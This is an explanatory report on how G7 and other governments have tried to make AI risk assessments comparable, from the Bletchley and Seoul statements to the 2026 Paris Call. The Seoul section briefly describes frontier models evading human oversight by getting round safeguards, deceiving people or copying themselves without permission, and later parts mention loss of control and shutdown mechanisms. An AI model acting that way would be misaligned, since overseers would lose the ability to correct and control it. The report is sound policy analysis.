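# International cooperation on AI risk assessment: the G7 ministers' commitments and what joint work between governments has produced

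## What the G7 ministers agreed in May 2026

On 29 May 2026 the digital and technology ministers of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies and the European Union, met in Paris and adopted a joint declaration. One sentence concerns AI risk assessment, which means identifying what harm an AI system could cause, estimating how likely and severe it is, and judging whether it is acceptable. The G7 ministers (2026) promised to "initiate discussions" to improve the "mutual understanding and comparability" of AI risk assessment frameworks. A framework is a written procedure that sets out which risks to examine, what evidence to use, and how to decide on the result. Governments, standards bodies and companies have written many of them, and it is often impossible to tell from two assessments made under different frameworks which system is more dangerous.

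### The G7, the OECD and the force of a declaration

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. The group has no founding treaty, no permanent staff and no power to make rules. The presidency rotates among its members each calendar year, and the government holding it hosts the meetings and leads the drafting. France holds the presidency in 2026 and the United States takes over in 2027. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026), listed all seven states and the EU as participants in Paris, along with five invited countries (Brazil, India, Kenya, South Korea and Switzerland) and the OECD. The declaration, however, is in the name of the G7 ministers alone.

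Unlike the G7, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is based on a treaty and has a large professional staff in Paris. It produces statistics, research and policy recommendations for its member governments, most of them wealthy. The G7 has no staff of its own, so it relies on the OECD's. According to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*, the French presidency asked the OECD before the May meeting for a discussion paper on the economic benefits of openly available AI, and the ministers cited that paper in their declaration.

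A ministerial declaration is not legally binding, because the governments that adopt it do not intend it to be. States create legal obligations when they consent to be bound, usually by signing and ratifying a treaty. Treaties normally have articles on when they enter into force and how disputes are handled. The Paris declaration has no such articles, and no parliament had to approve it. A government that ignores it risks little more than some loss of standing with its partners.

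Reaching agreement still took months of negotiation, according to AFP's *IA, cybersécurité, mineurs* (2026), a news agency report from the morning of the meeting. Every member has to accept every sentence. The hardest subject was the energy that AI consumes. French officials told AFP that the phrase "environmental impact" of digital technology had been a red line for Washington, and the ministers settled on a heading about "resilience and resource efficiency" instead. Jason Oxman, who heads ITI, an American trade association whose members include Apple, Amazon, Google and Nvidia, told AFP he hoped governments would regulate only where it was vital and necessary. AFP's *Protection des mineurs, IA et impact énergétique* (2026), published after the meeting, called the result relatively cautious. This reporting doesn't describe a dispute over risk assessment, but the sentence on that subject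 also had to be acceptable to all eight parties, including a United States wary of new commitments.

### The passage on secure AI

The sentence appears in a three-paragraph passage headed "Promoting Secure AI". The ministers began with the benefits they expect from AI in productivity, public services, science and healthcare, then described two kinds of risk. AI systems "may introduce and be subject to certain risks" arising, for example, from design flaws or cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Malicious people may also misuse the systems, for instance in cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities.

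The ministers offered both lists as examples, so neither is exhaustive, but the examples cover a narrow range of risks. The OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability*, a page on the work of one of its expert groups, lists bias, discrimination, manipulation of consumers, polarisation of opinion, infringement of privacy and widespread surveillance as risks that are already materialising. The ministers' passage names none of these. The G7 wants the OECD to take part in the talks, but the OECD has been working from a different list. This is a small example of the problem the talks are meant to address, because two frameworks that start from different harms can both be thorough and still produce almost nothing that can be compared. The passage also doesn't mention the possibility that people lose control of an AI system. That risk does appear in a statement that the French presidency issued in October,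 as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*.

The ministers proposed only general responses to the risks. They wanted a "pro-innovation approach", governments that understand advanced AI, and the use of technology to build resilience. They called these essential to sustaining trust and to "encouraging responsible approaches to development, design and broad adoption". They did not describe what a responsible developer does or give developers any instructions.

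The ministers also commended the revised Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire in which AI organisations describe how they manage risk. The OECD (2026) launched a second version of the framework alongside the meeting.

The ministers committed to starting the talks "under France's G7 presidency", which in practice means before the end of 2026. The talks are to bring together "various stakeholders", of whom the ministers named two: the OECD, and AI institutes that belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models or studies their risks. It makes sense to invite both, because the institutes know how to test models and the OECD has spent years comparing policy documents. An earlier workstream of the OECD's network of experts set out a five-step plan for finding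 common ground in AI risk assessment, which the talks can build on. The first step was to map existing standards and frameworks onto a single top-level scheme.

Comparability is only one of the talks' purposes. The same sentence also mentions promoting innovation and driving the adoption of AI, which the Japanese translation of the G7 text treats as aims parallel to comparability. These aims can support each other. The OECD's *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* argues that frameworks that work together would make enforcement and compliance cheaper, which ought to help companies that sell in several countries. But the aims can also conflict. If buyers could compare honest assessments of rival products, they would presumably stop buying some of those products. The ministers did not say which aim should take priority in such a case.

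The wording of the ministers' commitments on secure AI leans towards adoption. The word "adoption" appears six times in the three paragraphs, and "safety" never appears, although the UK government's web page for the text, *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026), lists these commitments under "AI safety". The main clause of the declaration's preamble also emphasises open AI and adoption by small firms, with security following in a subordinate clause ("while ensuring that AI is secure").

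The passage sets no deadline other than the end of the French presidency. It includes no budget and does not list the frameworks to compare. The ministers did not specify what the talks should produce, such as a report, a table or a shared method, so a single meeting of the right people would satisfy the wording. They also did not require companies to publish an assessment or submit one to anyone.

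Governments also described the promise differently in their own publications. The UK government's *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*, a press release from the day of the meeting, says the countries agreed to further discussions on "a mutual understanding" of the frameworks, to boost public trust and let innovation flourish. It does not mention comparability. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications left the talks out of its English summary of 1 June, but included both mutual understanding and comparability in *Ｇ７デジタル・技術大臣会合について* (2026), a set of slides prepared later that month for a panel on protecting minors. One should not read too much into these omissions, but the two terms do mean different things, as the steps of an assessment show.

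### The steps of a risk assessment

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to put a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions about medicines. The figures that follow are invented.

1. **Identify.** The chain lists what could go wrong. The chatbot might recommend a dangerous dose, overlook a harmful combination of drugs, or leak someone's medical details. Each of these harms then goes through the remaining steps; take the dangerous dose.
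2. **Analyse.** The chain estimates likelihood and severity. Its staff put 1,000 questions about doses to the chatbot and find five answers that could seriously hurt someone, a rate of 0.5 per cent. Customers will ask about 2,000 such questions a day, so the chain should expect ten dangerous answers daily. If one customer in fifty acts on a wrong answer without checking it, that makes 0.2 cases a day, or 73 a year.
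3. **Judge against a criterion.** Before the test, the chain had decided that it would tolerate at most one such case a year. Seventy-three is too many.
4. **Treat.** The chain changes the system. A pharmacist now checks every answer about a dose before the customer sees it. If pharmacists catch 99 of every 100 dangerous answers, the expected number falls to 0.73 a year, which is within the limit.
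5. **Monitor.** The chain records complaints and near misses, and it repeats the test whenever the supplier updates the underlying model, because the rate of 0.5 per cent belonged to the old version.

Strictly speaking, risk assessment consists of identifying, analysing and judging risks. Treating and monitoring them are part of the broader process of risk management, but frameworks usually cover all five steps because treatment changes the risk and monitoring shows whether the estimate was accurate.

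An evaluation is much narrower than a risk assessment. It tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, and in the example it is the set of 1,000 questions and the five bad answers. (General standards on risk management confusingly use "risk evaluation" for the judging step.) The test supplied only one of the numbers. The volume of questions came from the chain's records, and the limit of one case a year came from its management. The figure of one customer in fifty acting without checking was a guess with no very reliable basis, though the final figure depends on it as much as on the test. A smaller chain with the same chatbot and test result, but 100 questions a day and a limit of five cases a year, expects between three and four cases, so it makes the opposite decision and launches without a pharmacist in the loop.

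People who write about AI policy often conflate safety testing with risk assessment. The United Nations telecommunications agency, the ITU (2025), defined safety testing protocols in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* as methods used "to ensure that AI systems operate as intended" and without causing harm. No test can ensure this, because it can only reveal faults under the conditions the testers chose. Someone must still work out how often those conditions will arise and whether the result is tolerable. The EU's AI Act, which the ITU cites in the same place, goes beyond testing by requiring providers of high-risk systems to assess and mitigate risks, keep detailed documentation and arrange for human oversight.

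### From mutual understanding to mutual recognition

Two governments, or two companies, can align their assessments to very different degrees. Suppose the pharmacy chain is Canadian, and a Japanese chain has rated a similar chatbot a "moderate" risk under a Japanese framework.

| Step on the scale | What it would mean here | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual understanding | The Canadians know which harms the Japanese framework covers and what "moderate" stands for in it | Published frameworks, translation, agreed terms |
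| Comparability | The Canadians can tell which of the two chatbots is riskier, and roughly by how much | Disclosure of the rates, test conditions and assumptions behind each rating |
| Common method | Both chains use the same questions, the same scoring and the same way of getting from a score to a risk | Agreement on one procedure, for which each side gives up some of its own |
| Mutual recognition | Canada's regulator accepts the Japanese assessment and does not ask for a new one | Trust in foreign assessors and, as a rule, a legal basis |

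Each row requires more than the one before it. Officials can reach mutual understanding by exchanging documents. Comparability requires someone to disclose figures, often a company that regards them as confidential. For a common method, governments have to agree on which harms matter and how to measure them, and the differences between the G7's and the OECD's examples of risk suggest that this would take time. Under mutual recognition, a government relies on work done elsewhere to keep its own citizens safe.

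Governments can skip steps on this scale. For example, a government may recognise a foreign assessment made by a different method if it considers that method as strict as its own. Two assessments can be comparable even if they reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot, as long as a reader can find the source of the disagreement, such as different guesses about how many customers check the leaflet. The OECD's "interoperability" fits somewhere between comparability and a common method. The frameworks remain separate, but a company can reuse much of the work it did for one to satisfy another.

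The ministers wrote of the comparability of *frameworks*, but regulators and buyers mostly need comparable *assessments*. A crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another, makes the frameworks comparable as documents. Both might contain the line "test the system for dangerous errors". But the Canadian chain could have tested with 1,000 questions and the Japanese chain with 50 easier ones, and the crosswalk would not show the difference. The declaration leaves open which kind of comparability the talks should pursue.

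On the scale, the May commitment goes as far as comparability, and only as a subject for discussion. The British government's account of it goes only as far as mutual understanding. Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* reported that at their October meeting the ministers agreed to consider common methods. Adopting them would go further than comparability, but this too was only an agreement to consider. The May text does not address mutual recognition.

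### Kinds of evidence

Promises are among the weaker signs of how far governments have moved along this scale. A diplomatic text shows what governments were willing to put in writing and in whose name, but someone still has to do the work. Shared scientific reviews, in which researchers from many countries summarize what they know about AI risk, could show that experts agree on the dangers. That is mutual understanding of the risks, but it leaves each government free to judge them as it likes.

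Joint tests are the most direct way to try out a common method. When institutes in several countries test the same model, they can compare their results and look for the cause of any difference. These tests inform only the analysis step, and only the part of it that testing can reach. Company reports that answer the same questionnaire are relevant to comparability because readers can try to compare the answers, but the companies are describing themselves. Crosswalks show where frameworks overlap in wording, with the limits illustrated by the example of the two chatbots.

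An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or, in some definitions, came close to it. Records of incidents could show whether an assessment was right, provided that someone noticed and reported the harm, while all the other sources concern what people expect or intend. Finally, case histories from other fields can show what it took for governments to accept one another's assessments of other hazards, how long they needed, and which institutions they built. How much of that applies to AI depends on whether AI resembles those hazards in the ways that made agreement possible, above all whether what is being assessed stays the same long enough for a second country to rely on the first one's result.

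## What governments have promised, and who signed

Governments have written joint texts about AI risk since 2023. Diplomats negotiate these texts word by word, so the choice of verb matters. Ministers who "recognise" a need agree that it exists but promise nothing, and those who "plan" to do something state an intention they can drop without breaking their word. "Commit" is about the strongest verb used in a text that isn't legally binding. The signatories matter just as much, because most of the companies that build frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time) are based in the United States and China.

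### Bletchley and Seoul

The series starts with the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU adopted on 1 November 2023 at a summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. The United States and China both signed. The signatories said their agenda "will focus on" identifying risks of shared concern and building a scientific understanding of them, and that each country would develop its own policies in response. They did not promise to assess risks together, and they placed a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including testing, on developers. The declaration sits at mutual understanding, the lowest level on the scale that runs up to mutual recognition.

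A second summit followed six months later in Seoul, where ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU went much further. China did not sign this time. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), adopted on 22 May, includes language on risk thresholds. A risk threshold is a level of capability or estimated harm at which a developer or government has said it will act.

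The ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academia to identify the level at which the risk from a frontier model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". The threshold therefore applies to the risk before safeguards are taken into account. In the pharmacy chatbot example, it would apply to the chain's estimate of 73 dangerous cases a year with no pharmacist checking the answers, not to its estimate of 0.73 with one. A model that crosses the threshold may still be fit for release, but only with safeguards.

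The ministers gave two examples of capabilities that could pose severe risks. A model might meaningfully help people outside governments to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. Or it might evade human oversight, for instance by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying itself without permission. The ministers attached no number to either example and did not define "meaningfully", so two governments could both adopt the Seoul wording and still set very different thresholds.

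The ministers suggested that the overall assessment consider a model's capabilities, limitations and tendencies, how well its safeguards withstand attack, its foreseeable uses and misuses, and where and how widely people would use it. The list is sensible and covers much more than testing. But the criteria only "may include" these things, so a framework could omit half of them and still be consistent with the statement.

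The clearest precedent for the G7 ministers' (2026) promise on comparability also came from Seoul, two years earlier. Working through their AI institutes, governments there "plan to share" good practice and evaluation datasets "as appropriate", and to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing. They "aim towards interoperability" in this work.

The ministers stated an "ambition" to develop proposals for thresholds before the next summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025. That summit ended without agreed thresholds, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign its final statement. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, much of the talk in Paris was about reducing regulation. JD Vance, the American vice-president, warned that "excessive regulation" could kill a transformative industry, though he added that light regulation did not mean dismissing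 every safety concern. Thresholds remained mainly in commitments that companies had made separately in Seoul.

### The turn to adoption

Paris was part of a wider change. Shamir and Khullar (2025) argued in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* that governments had shifted their focus from safety to innovation, sovereignty and competition. The British AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The G7 leaders' main text on AI that June was a statement on "AI for prosperity". Shamir and Khullar suggested that the change happened because countries competed harder to profit from AI systems as they rapidly became more capable. That is plausible for 2025, but it can't be the whole explanation, because G7 governments returned to the subject of risk in 2026 even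 though capabilities kept growing.

The G7 ministers adopted their Montréal declaration on 9 December 2025 (G7, 2025). Its section on AI, headed "Artificial Intelligence for Growth", mostly concerns small firms, skills and the use of AI in government. The ministers "recognize the need" for more trust in AI systems and mention sector-specific and risk-based approaches as ways to build it. A risk-based approach, in which greater dangers bring stricter rules, requires someone to assess the danger. The ministers did not say who would do this, and they did not promise to carry out assessments or compare them. They asked a working group to "assess the potential societal impacts" of quantum computing and related technologies, not of AI.

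At Montréal, the ministers "encourage the OECD to explore" giving guidance that would help users understand the reports companies file under the Hiroshima reporting framework. They evidently thought publishing the reports was not enough. The request is modest, but it is the part of the Montréal statement that matters most for comparability.

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Industry, Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2025) lists the declaration as the outcome document of the two-day meeting, so it was a joint text to which the United States was a party. Some of its wording was close to what Washington had asked for. Fox News' *White House official presses allies to free AI from innovation-killing regulations* reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, opened the meeting by urging ministers to remove regulatory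 obstacles. He told Fox News that the administration wanted "smart, sector-specific regulations tailored to each nation's priorities". The declaration also uses the term "sector-specific", although several other governments may have wanted it too.

### The G7 leaders at Évian

Risk returned to the G7 leaders' agenda in June 2026, partly because of a dispute over access. Shortly before the Évian summit of 15 to 17 June, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the newest models from the American AI company Anthropic. Anthropic took the models offline to comply, but said the security concern did not warrant the step. President Emmanuel Macron of France told reporters it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but called the reaction "strictly nationalist", according to *French president urges US to share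 cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (KSAT, 2026), an Associated Press report.

In a joint statement on the last day, the leaders said they would task finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts with assessing how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets, as Reuters reported in Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. This commitment is stronger than anything in the Montréal text because the leaders gave the work to officials who have staff and can be asked for results. But it covers only AI's effects on the economy, and the officials could assess those well without testing whether a particular model would help to build a weapon.

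The statement was most specific about finance. The summary in MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026) mentions information sharing between financial regulators, banks and technology companies, and says finance ministers and central bank governors will examine opportunities and risks in their sector. Within four months, in October, G7 finance leaders approved tabletop exercises (crisis rehearsals on paper) to test their response to cyberattacks that use AI. The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks* quoted Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, as saying that deputies had discussed the idea before ministers approved it.

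The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give countries or companies outside the United States access to advanced American models. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* describes it as a possible way around the American restrictions, for use in cyber defence. The scheme affects risk assessment indirectly, because a government whose experts cannot access a model must rely on others' reports about it.

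Several company heads joined the leaders for lunch. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing and provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, told the Associated Press that people had made a number of proposals. "I think the consensus was we need something," he said. The agreement went about that far, and the digital ministers were left to work out what that "something" should be.

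### The high-level group that France wanted

France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, held meetings with her G7 counterparts in September and October to seek their commitment to a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. This is her own later account to the French Senate, which Politico Europe reported and UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026) relayed. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, also said he had talked to his counterparts about an organisation to tackle AI safety, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026), published on 22 September.

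The October 20 meeting took place online. All seven states, the EU and the OECD took part in the session on AI security. It ended in a presidency statement, a summary issued in the chair's own name that the other participants have not adopted as a joint text. Japan's communications ministry published a provisional translation, which 春夏冬 described in detail.

The statement is carefully worded. Ministers and representatives "discussed" measures that developers could take to identify, assess and mitigate risks at every stage, including before a model reaches the market. The French presidency, not the G7, "recognised" that the risks are global. The statement describes a need for a coordinated and convergent approach to understanding risks and sharing information about them. Members "were able to consider" several ways to strengthen coordination, including the high-level group.

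The statement also lists existing efforts to build on, in voluntary cooperation with developers and independent experts: the Network, three sets of standards bodies, the OECD's working party on AI governance and the Hiroshima reporting framework. A footnote names four G7 channels that already deal with parts of the subject: the digital and technology working group, a working group of national cybersecurity agencies, a group of cyber experts from financial authorities, and a cyber group under the foreign ministers.

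The presidency statement describes the proposed high-level group as a way to ease coordination between these channels, especially after a serious and fast-moving development, but Le Hénanff told senators about a group that would test models. Coordination needs a few senior officials with authority to call one another, whereas testing needs engineers, computing power and access to the models. France may have wanted both, or it may have scaled the proposal down to win over a reluctant member. Either way, it was not clear what the other ministers would have been agreeing to.

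Some early reports made the outcome sound firmer than it was. Jiji Press wrote the next day that the G7 had "agreed to strengthen cooperation" on AI safety, and that ministers had agreed to consider common methods of assessing risk. The presidency statement, as 春夏冬 reports it, supports "discussed" and "considered" much better than "agreed". An agreement to *consider* something is weak enough that both accounts could describe the same conversation. But a reader who took the news report at its word would think that seven governments had adopted a position, and they had not. (Jiji also called this the ministers' first gathering since May, so the September meeting in Le Hénanff's account was perhaps an informal one.)

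Le Hénanff told the senators that her effort had not succeeded because the United States preferred its own approach. topontiki.gr (2026), a Greek news site that relayed Politico's report, quotes her as saying that Washington was not willing at this stage to issue a joint statement with the other six countries and had asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment. She said she regretted this and that France would carry on "as Europeans", drawing on its AI institute, INESIA, and the public research institute Inria.

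That one refusal was enough to prevent a joint text. The United States did, however, join the other G7 members in a statement that included a passage on AI risk, which their foreign ministers issued when they met in Paris on 9 and 10 November. Day.Az's *G7 ölkələri süni intellekt texnologiyalarının təhlükəsizliyinin vacibliyini vurğulayıb* reports that the ministers noted social and economic risks from emerging AI, warned that malicious actors could use it for cyberattacks and crime, and stressed the importance of security in governing it. The United States seems to have objected more to creating a new body than to describing the dangers.

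Le Hénanff proposed to reopen the talks in December. On 1 December she was in Brussels with other EU ministers, calling for Europe to play an important part in shaping AI safety frameworks. UA.News' report on the meeting, *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, does not mention the G7 talks restarting.

### The American, French and Japanese arguments

The White House answered the French proposal through an official who spoke to Politico anonymously. The official described the group as a body without clearly defined responsibilities that would create unnecessary bureaucracy. He or she pointed instead to President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which brings government and industry together to speed up innovation and deploy models safely. (Trump had by then begun to promote "superintelligence" as a replacement for the term "artificial intelligence".)

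Kratsios had explained this position more fully in Montréal, where he said that governments should avoid "weighing down innovators with undue regulatory burdens". He objected to sweeping new rule books, but not to all regulation. He thought the benefits of AI would not be fully realised under complete deregulation, because people have to trust the technology before they adopt it widely, and rules that protect the public help to earn that trust. On this view, each country should regulate sector by sector according to its own priorities, and a common international procedure adds to the regulatory burden without adding much trust.

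The complaint about vagueness has some merit, given the two different descriptions of the group. The United States also has a practical advantage, because many of the leading developers are on its territory and its officials can deal with them directly. But Washington asked its partners to wait for an American assessment, and Le Hénanff mentioned no date for it. It is also unclear whether the other governments will see the methods behind the results. If they see only a conclusion, they will have to decide whether to believe it without being able to compare it with anything.

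The French government argues that frontier models cross borders, both in how companies build and deploy them and in their effects. A country can therefore suffer from a model it never had the chance to examine. At Évian, Macron said "Our relevant agencies must first cooperate" so that governments could deal smoothly with one another on security and cybersecurity. He also appealed to American interests, arguing that nobody would buy AI from the United States for fear that it might be switched off at any moment. He wanted democracies to act together to keep the most advanced systems away from authoritarian governments.

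France also has commercial reasons for wanting coordination. It wants access to American models, and Macron said it would put more money into its own AI industry in case cooperation broke down. These reasons don't make the argument about borders wrong, but French officials have at least two aims in mind when they speak of coordination, and a deal on access could satisfy one without producing any shared assessment.

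Japan's case is more modest and perhaps easier for Washington to accept. At the October meeting, the internal affairs minister, Hisayuki Fujii, described the Hiroshima process, which Japan started in 2023, as a common foundation for governing AI that has to respond quickly to new risks. He offered to cooperate with the other G7 countries and the OECD on assessing risks and sharing information. On 9 November, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi argued for more exchange between countries on risk assessment, while stressing that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

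That points towards comparability, with each country keeping its own rules. It also suits Japan because, as 春夏冬 pointed out, a new international body would start a contest over its design and leadership, whereas building on existing work lets Japan contribute the framework it already runs. Meanwhile, Japan and France put AI security on the agenda of a bilateral meeting in Tokyo on 5 November, their first in this series for almost two years, according to 日本時事新聞's *日仏ICT政策協議、約1年11か月ぶりに東京で開催 AIセキュリティや量子技術を議論* (2026).

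### The Paris Call of 9 November 2026

Less than three weeks after the G7 meeting, France's President Macron convened a group that did not depend on American consent. Heads of state and government and company executives, some of whom joined remotely, signed a declaration on AI safety. The declaration, which is not a treaty, appears under different titles as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

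The signatory governments wrote that frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact". The French presidency had said almost exactly the same thing on 20 October, but only in its own name. The signatories also cited earlier efforts, including the Hiroshima process, the Évian meeting and the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.

The signatories made three commitments. They agreed to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, affirmed that everyone involved in AI is responsible according to their role, and agreed to share information, report incidents and set up early warning systems. The strength of the wording varies a great deal within these commitments.

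| Subject | Who | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| A common framework for evaluation and risk management | Policymakers, researchers and developers | "are committed to establishing" |
| Publishing non-sensitive findings of evaluations in a standard format | All signatories | "agree to publish" |
| Disclosing a model's capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | "commit to disclose" |
| Helping independent evaluators to examine models | Developers | Commit to support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
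| Mechanisms to shut a model down, including during training and internal use | Developers | "commit to implement" |
| Laws that clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage | Policymakers | "recognize the need" |
| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Policymakers | "commit to offer" |
| Common classification of incidents and timely information on serious ones | All signatories | "recognize the value" |
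| A new mechanism for cooperation on incidents | All signatories | Recognise the value of "exploring whether" it would help |

The Paris commitments on risk assessment go well beyond the May declaration. The G7 ministers had promised to discuss how to compare frameworks, while the Paris signatories said they would build one together, with common technical standards, tools and methods. They gave particular attention to misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to the risks of growing autonomy, including loss of control. The May declaration had also left unclear whether the talks should compare frameworks or actual assessments. The Paris signatories addressed this by promising to publish findings in a format meant "to ensure comparability" and to create a shared public repository for them.

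The word "non-sensitive" limits that promise. Governments would want to keep secret any detailed results about whether a model helps to build a biological weapon, so the repository may hold the least information on the subjects that matter most. Its contents "could encompass" testing protocols, benchmarks and the results of risk assessments and stress tests, but none of these is required.

France's original idea was a body to share information on incidents, but the signatories only recognised the value of exploring whether such a mechanism would help and what it might cover. So even without the United States taking part, governments and companies were not ready to create one.

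The Dutch government's copy of the declaration, dated the day after, lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Earlier reports give different numbers. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* listed ten companies but only six governments, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Libnanews, citing the Élysée, reported seven companies. Some signatures probably arrived after the first reports, but that wouldn't explain why the number of companies fell from ten to nine. The call remains open to others.

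BetaKit noted the most important absences, which are the United States and China among governments and Google and Meta among companies. Three G7 states did not sign: Germany, Italy and the United States. The EU did not sign as a body, and only three of its member states did. At least one company from each of the missing G7 countries signed, including Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States.

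The signatories committed to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised, under the oversight of those authorities. But for the three large American companies, the obvious authority belongs to a government that has not signed. OpenAI can disclose a model's known risks to whomever it likes, so its signature has some value there, but the declaration gives the British and Japanese governments no power over the company. Libnanews observed that the French communiqué sets no timetable for carrying out the commitments and no sanctions for ignoring them, and BetaKit doubted how far they could work without the two countries that lead in AI.

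### Forums with China and the rest of the world

China does not belong to the G7 and did not sign the Paris Call. China and the United States announced their own AI dialogue in September 2026, a month before the United States declined to join the G7 text. A dialogue obliges its participants to meet but does not require a common test or threshold, and this one leaves out the other G7 governments. Both countries also belong to APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies that met in Chengdu in July 2026, but APEC works by consensus and its commitments are voluntary.

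The G20, which includes China, India and Brazil as well as the G7 countries, has so far leaned away from a wider agreement on AI risk. At a meeting in North Carolina that ended on 2 September 2026, its innovation ministers called on countries to refrain from regulations that would hinder technological innovation by companies, including work with AI. Adnkronos' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026) reported that this was one of three principles in a joint statement. The ministers expected growth from technologies deployed "in a secure and reliable manner", which presumably involves assessing risk, but they set out no procedure for doing so.

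The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to change the G20's direction when Britain holds the presidency in 2027. He wants a "pact" on common AI standards at the leaders' summit in Manchester that November, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico analysis. Few people know what form the pact would take, and both the United States and China would have to agree to it. One person familiar with the discussions spoke of a "coalition of the willing", which suggests that the British government is preparing for the possibility that some countries will not join.

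EU ministers made a similar appeal in Brussels on 1 December. Hungary's technology minister said that the EU should speak with one voice and initiate an international agreement on AI safety. Hungary had earlier proposed placing external evaluators inside laboratories developing advanced models. Estonia's minister, Liisa-Ly Pakosta, wanted a global understanding of emerging risks such as propaganda and autonomous weapons. But the ministers spoke individually, and their priorities differed. Poland's Dariusz Standerski talked about investment and automated responses to cyberthreats, and Germany's Karsten Wildberger said that Europe had to catch up with the leaders in developing advanced models. None of these four countries is on the Dutch government's list of signatories to the Paris Call, although the call was open to all of them.

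### Signatures and conduct

The texts are decent evidence of what governments intend and where they agree. The Seoul ministers, the French presidency in October and the signatories in Paris all named misuse for weapons and loss of human control as the severe risks. These three groups had different memberships and named the same risks over two and a half years, so a common framework would have a reasonably solid starting point. The agreement on misuse is even wider, since it includes the United States in both May and November 2026.

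These diplomatic statements are poor evidence of what governments do. In Seoul, the United States joined the other signatories in recognising an "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations". At the time, an executive order required American developers to share safety test results with the government for systems that posed risks to national security, the economy or public health. Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, eight months after Seoul, according to Computer Weekly. The United States is still listed as a signatory to the Seoul statement, so someone who read only the diplomatic texts would not have noticed the change.

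A government that has not signed a commitment may still be working on AI risk. The United States declined to sign the October text, but in the same month the G7's finance leaders, including those from the United States, approved their joint exercises. The United States also told its partners that it was carrying out its own assessment.

The Paris Call contains one promise that outsiders can check. Its signatories said they would create a public repository of evaluation findings in a standard format. If they do, anyone will be able to see which governments and companies have contributed results, how recent those results are, and whether they can be compared.

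## Shared scientific reviews of AI risk

Governments that can't agree on a joint text can still work from the same evidence. Governments have commissioned two large scientific reviews of AI risk, whose authors assess published research but don't run their own tests. One is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit. The other comes from the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), which published its first report in July 2026.

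### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026 and covers research published before December 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report and leads a writing team of more than 30 people, mostly from universities and research institutes. The British AI Security Institute and Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, provide the secretariat.

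Governments take part mainly by nominating advisers. Australia, for example, chose Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*. Twenty-nine countries nominated someone, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. The countries include China and every G7 member except the United States. American researchers still helped write the report, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed it.

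The draft goes through two rounds of comment. Specialists first read early versions of the parts in their field. The writers then send a combined draft to the governments' advisers, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. The writers consider the comments and use them "where appropriate". The governments' advisers give only technical feedback, so no government can insist on a change. The chair is responsible for the final text.

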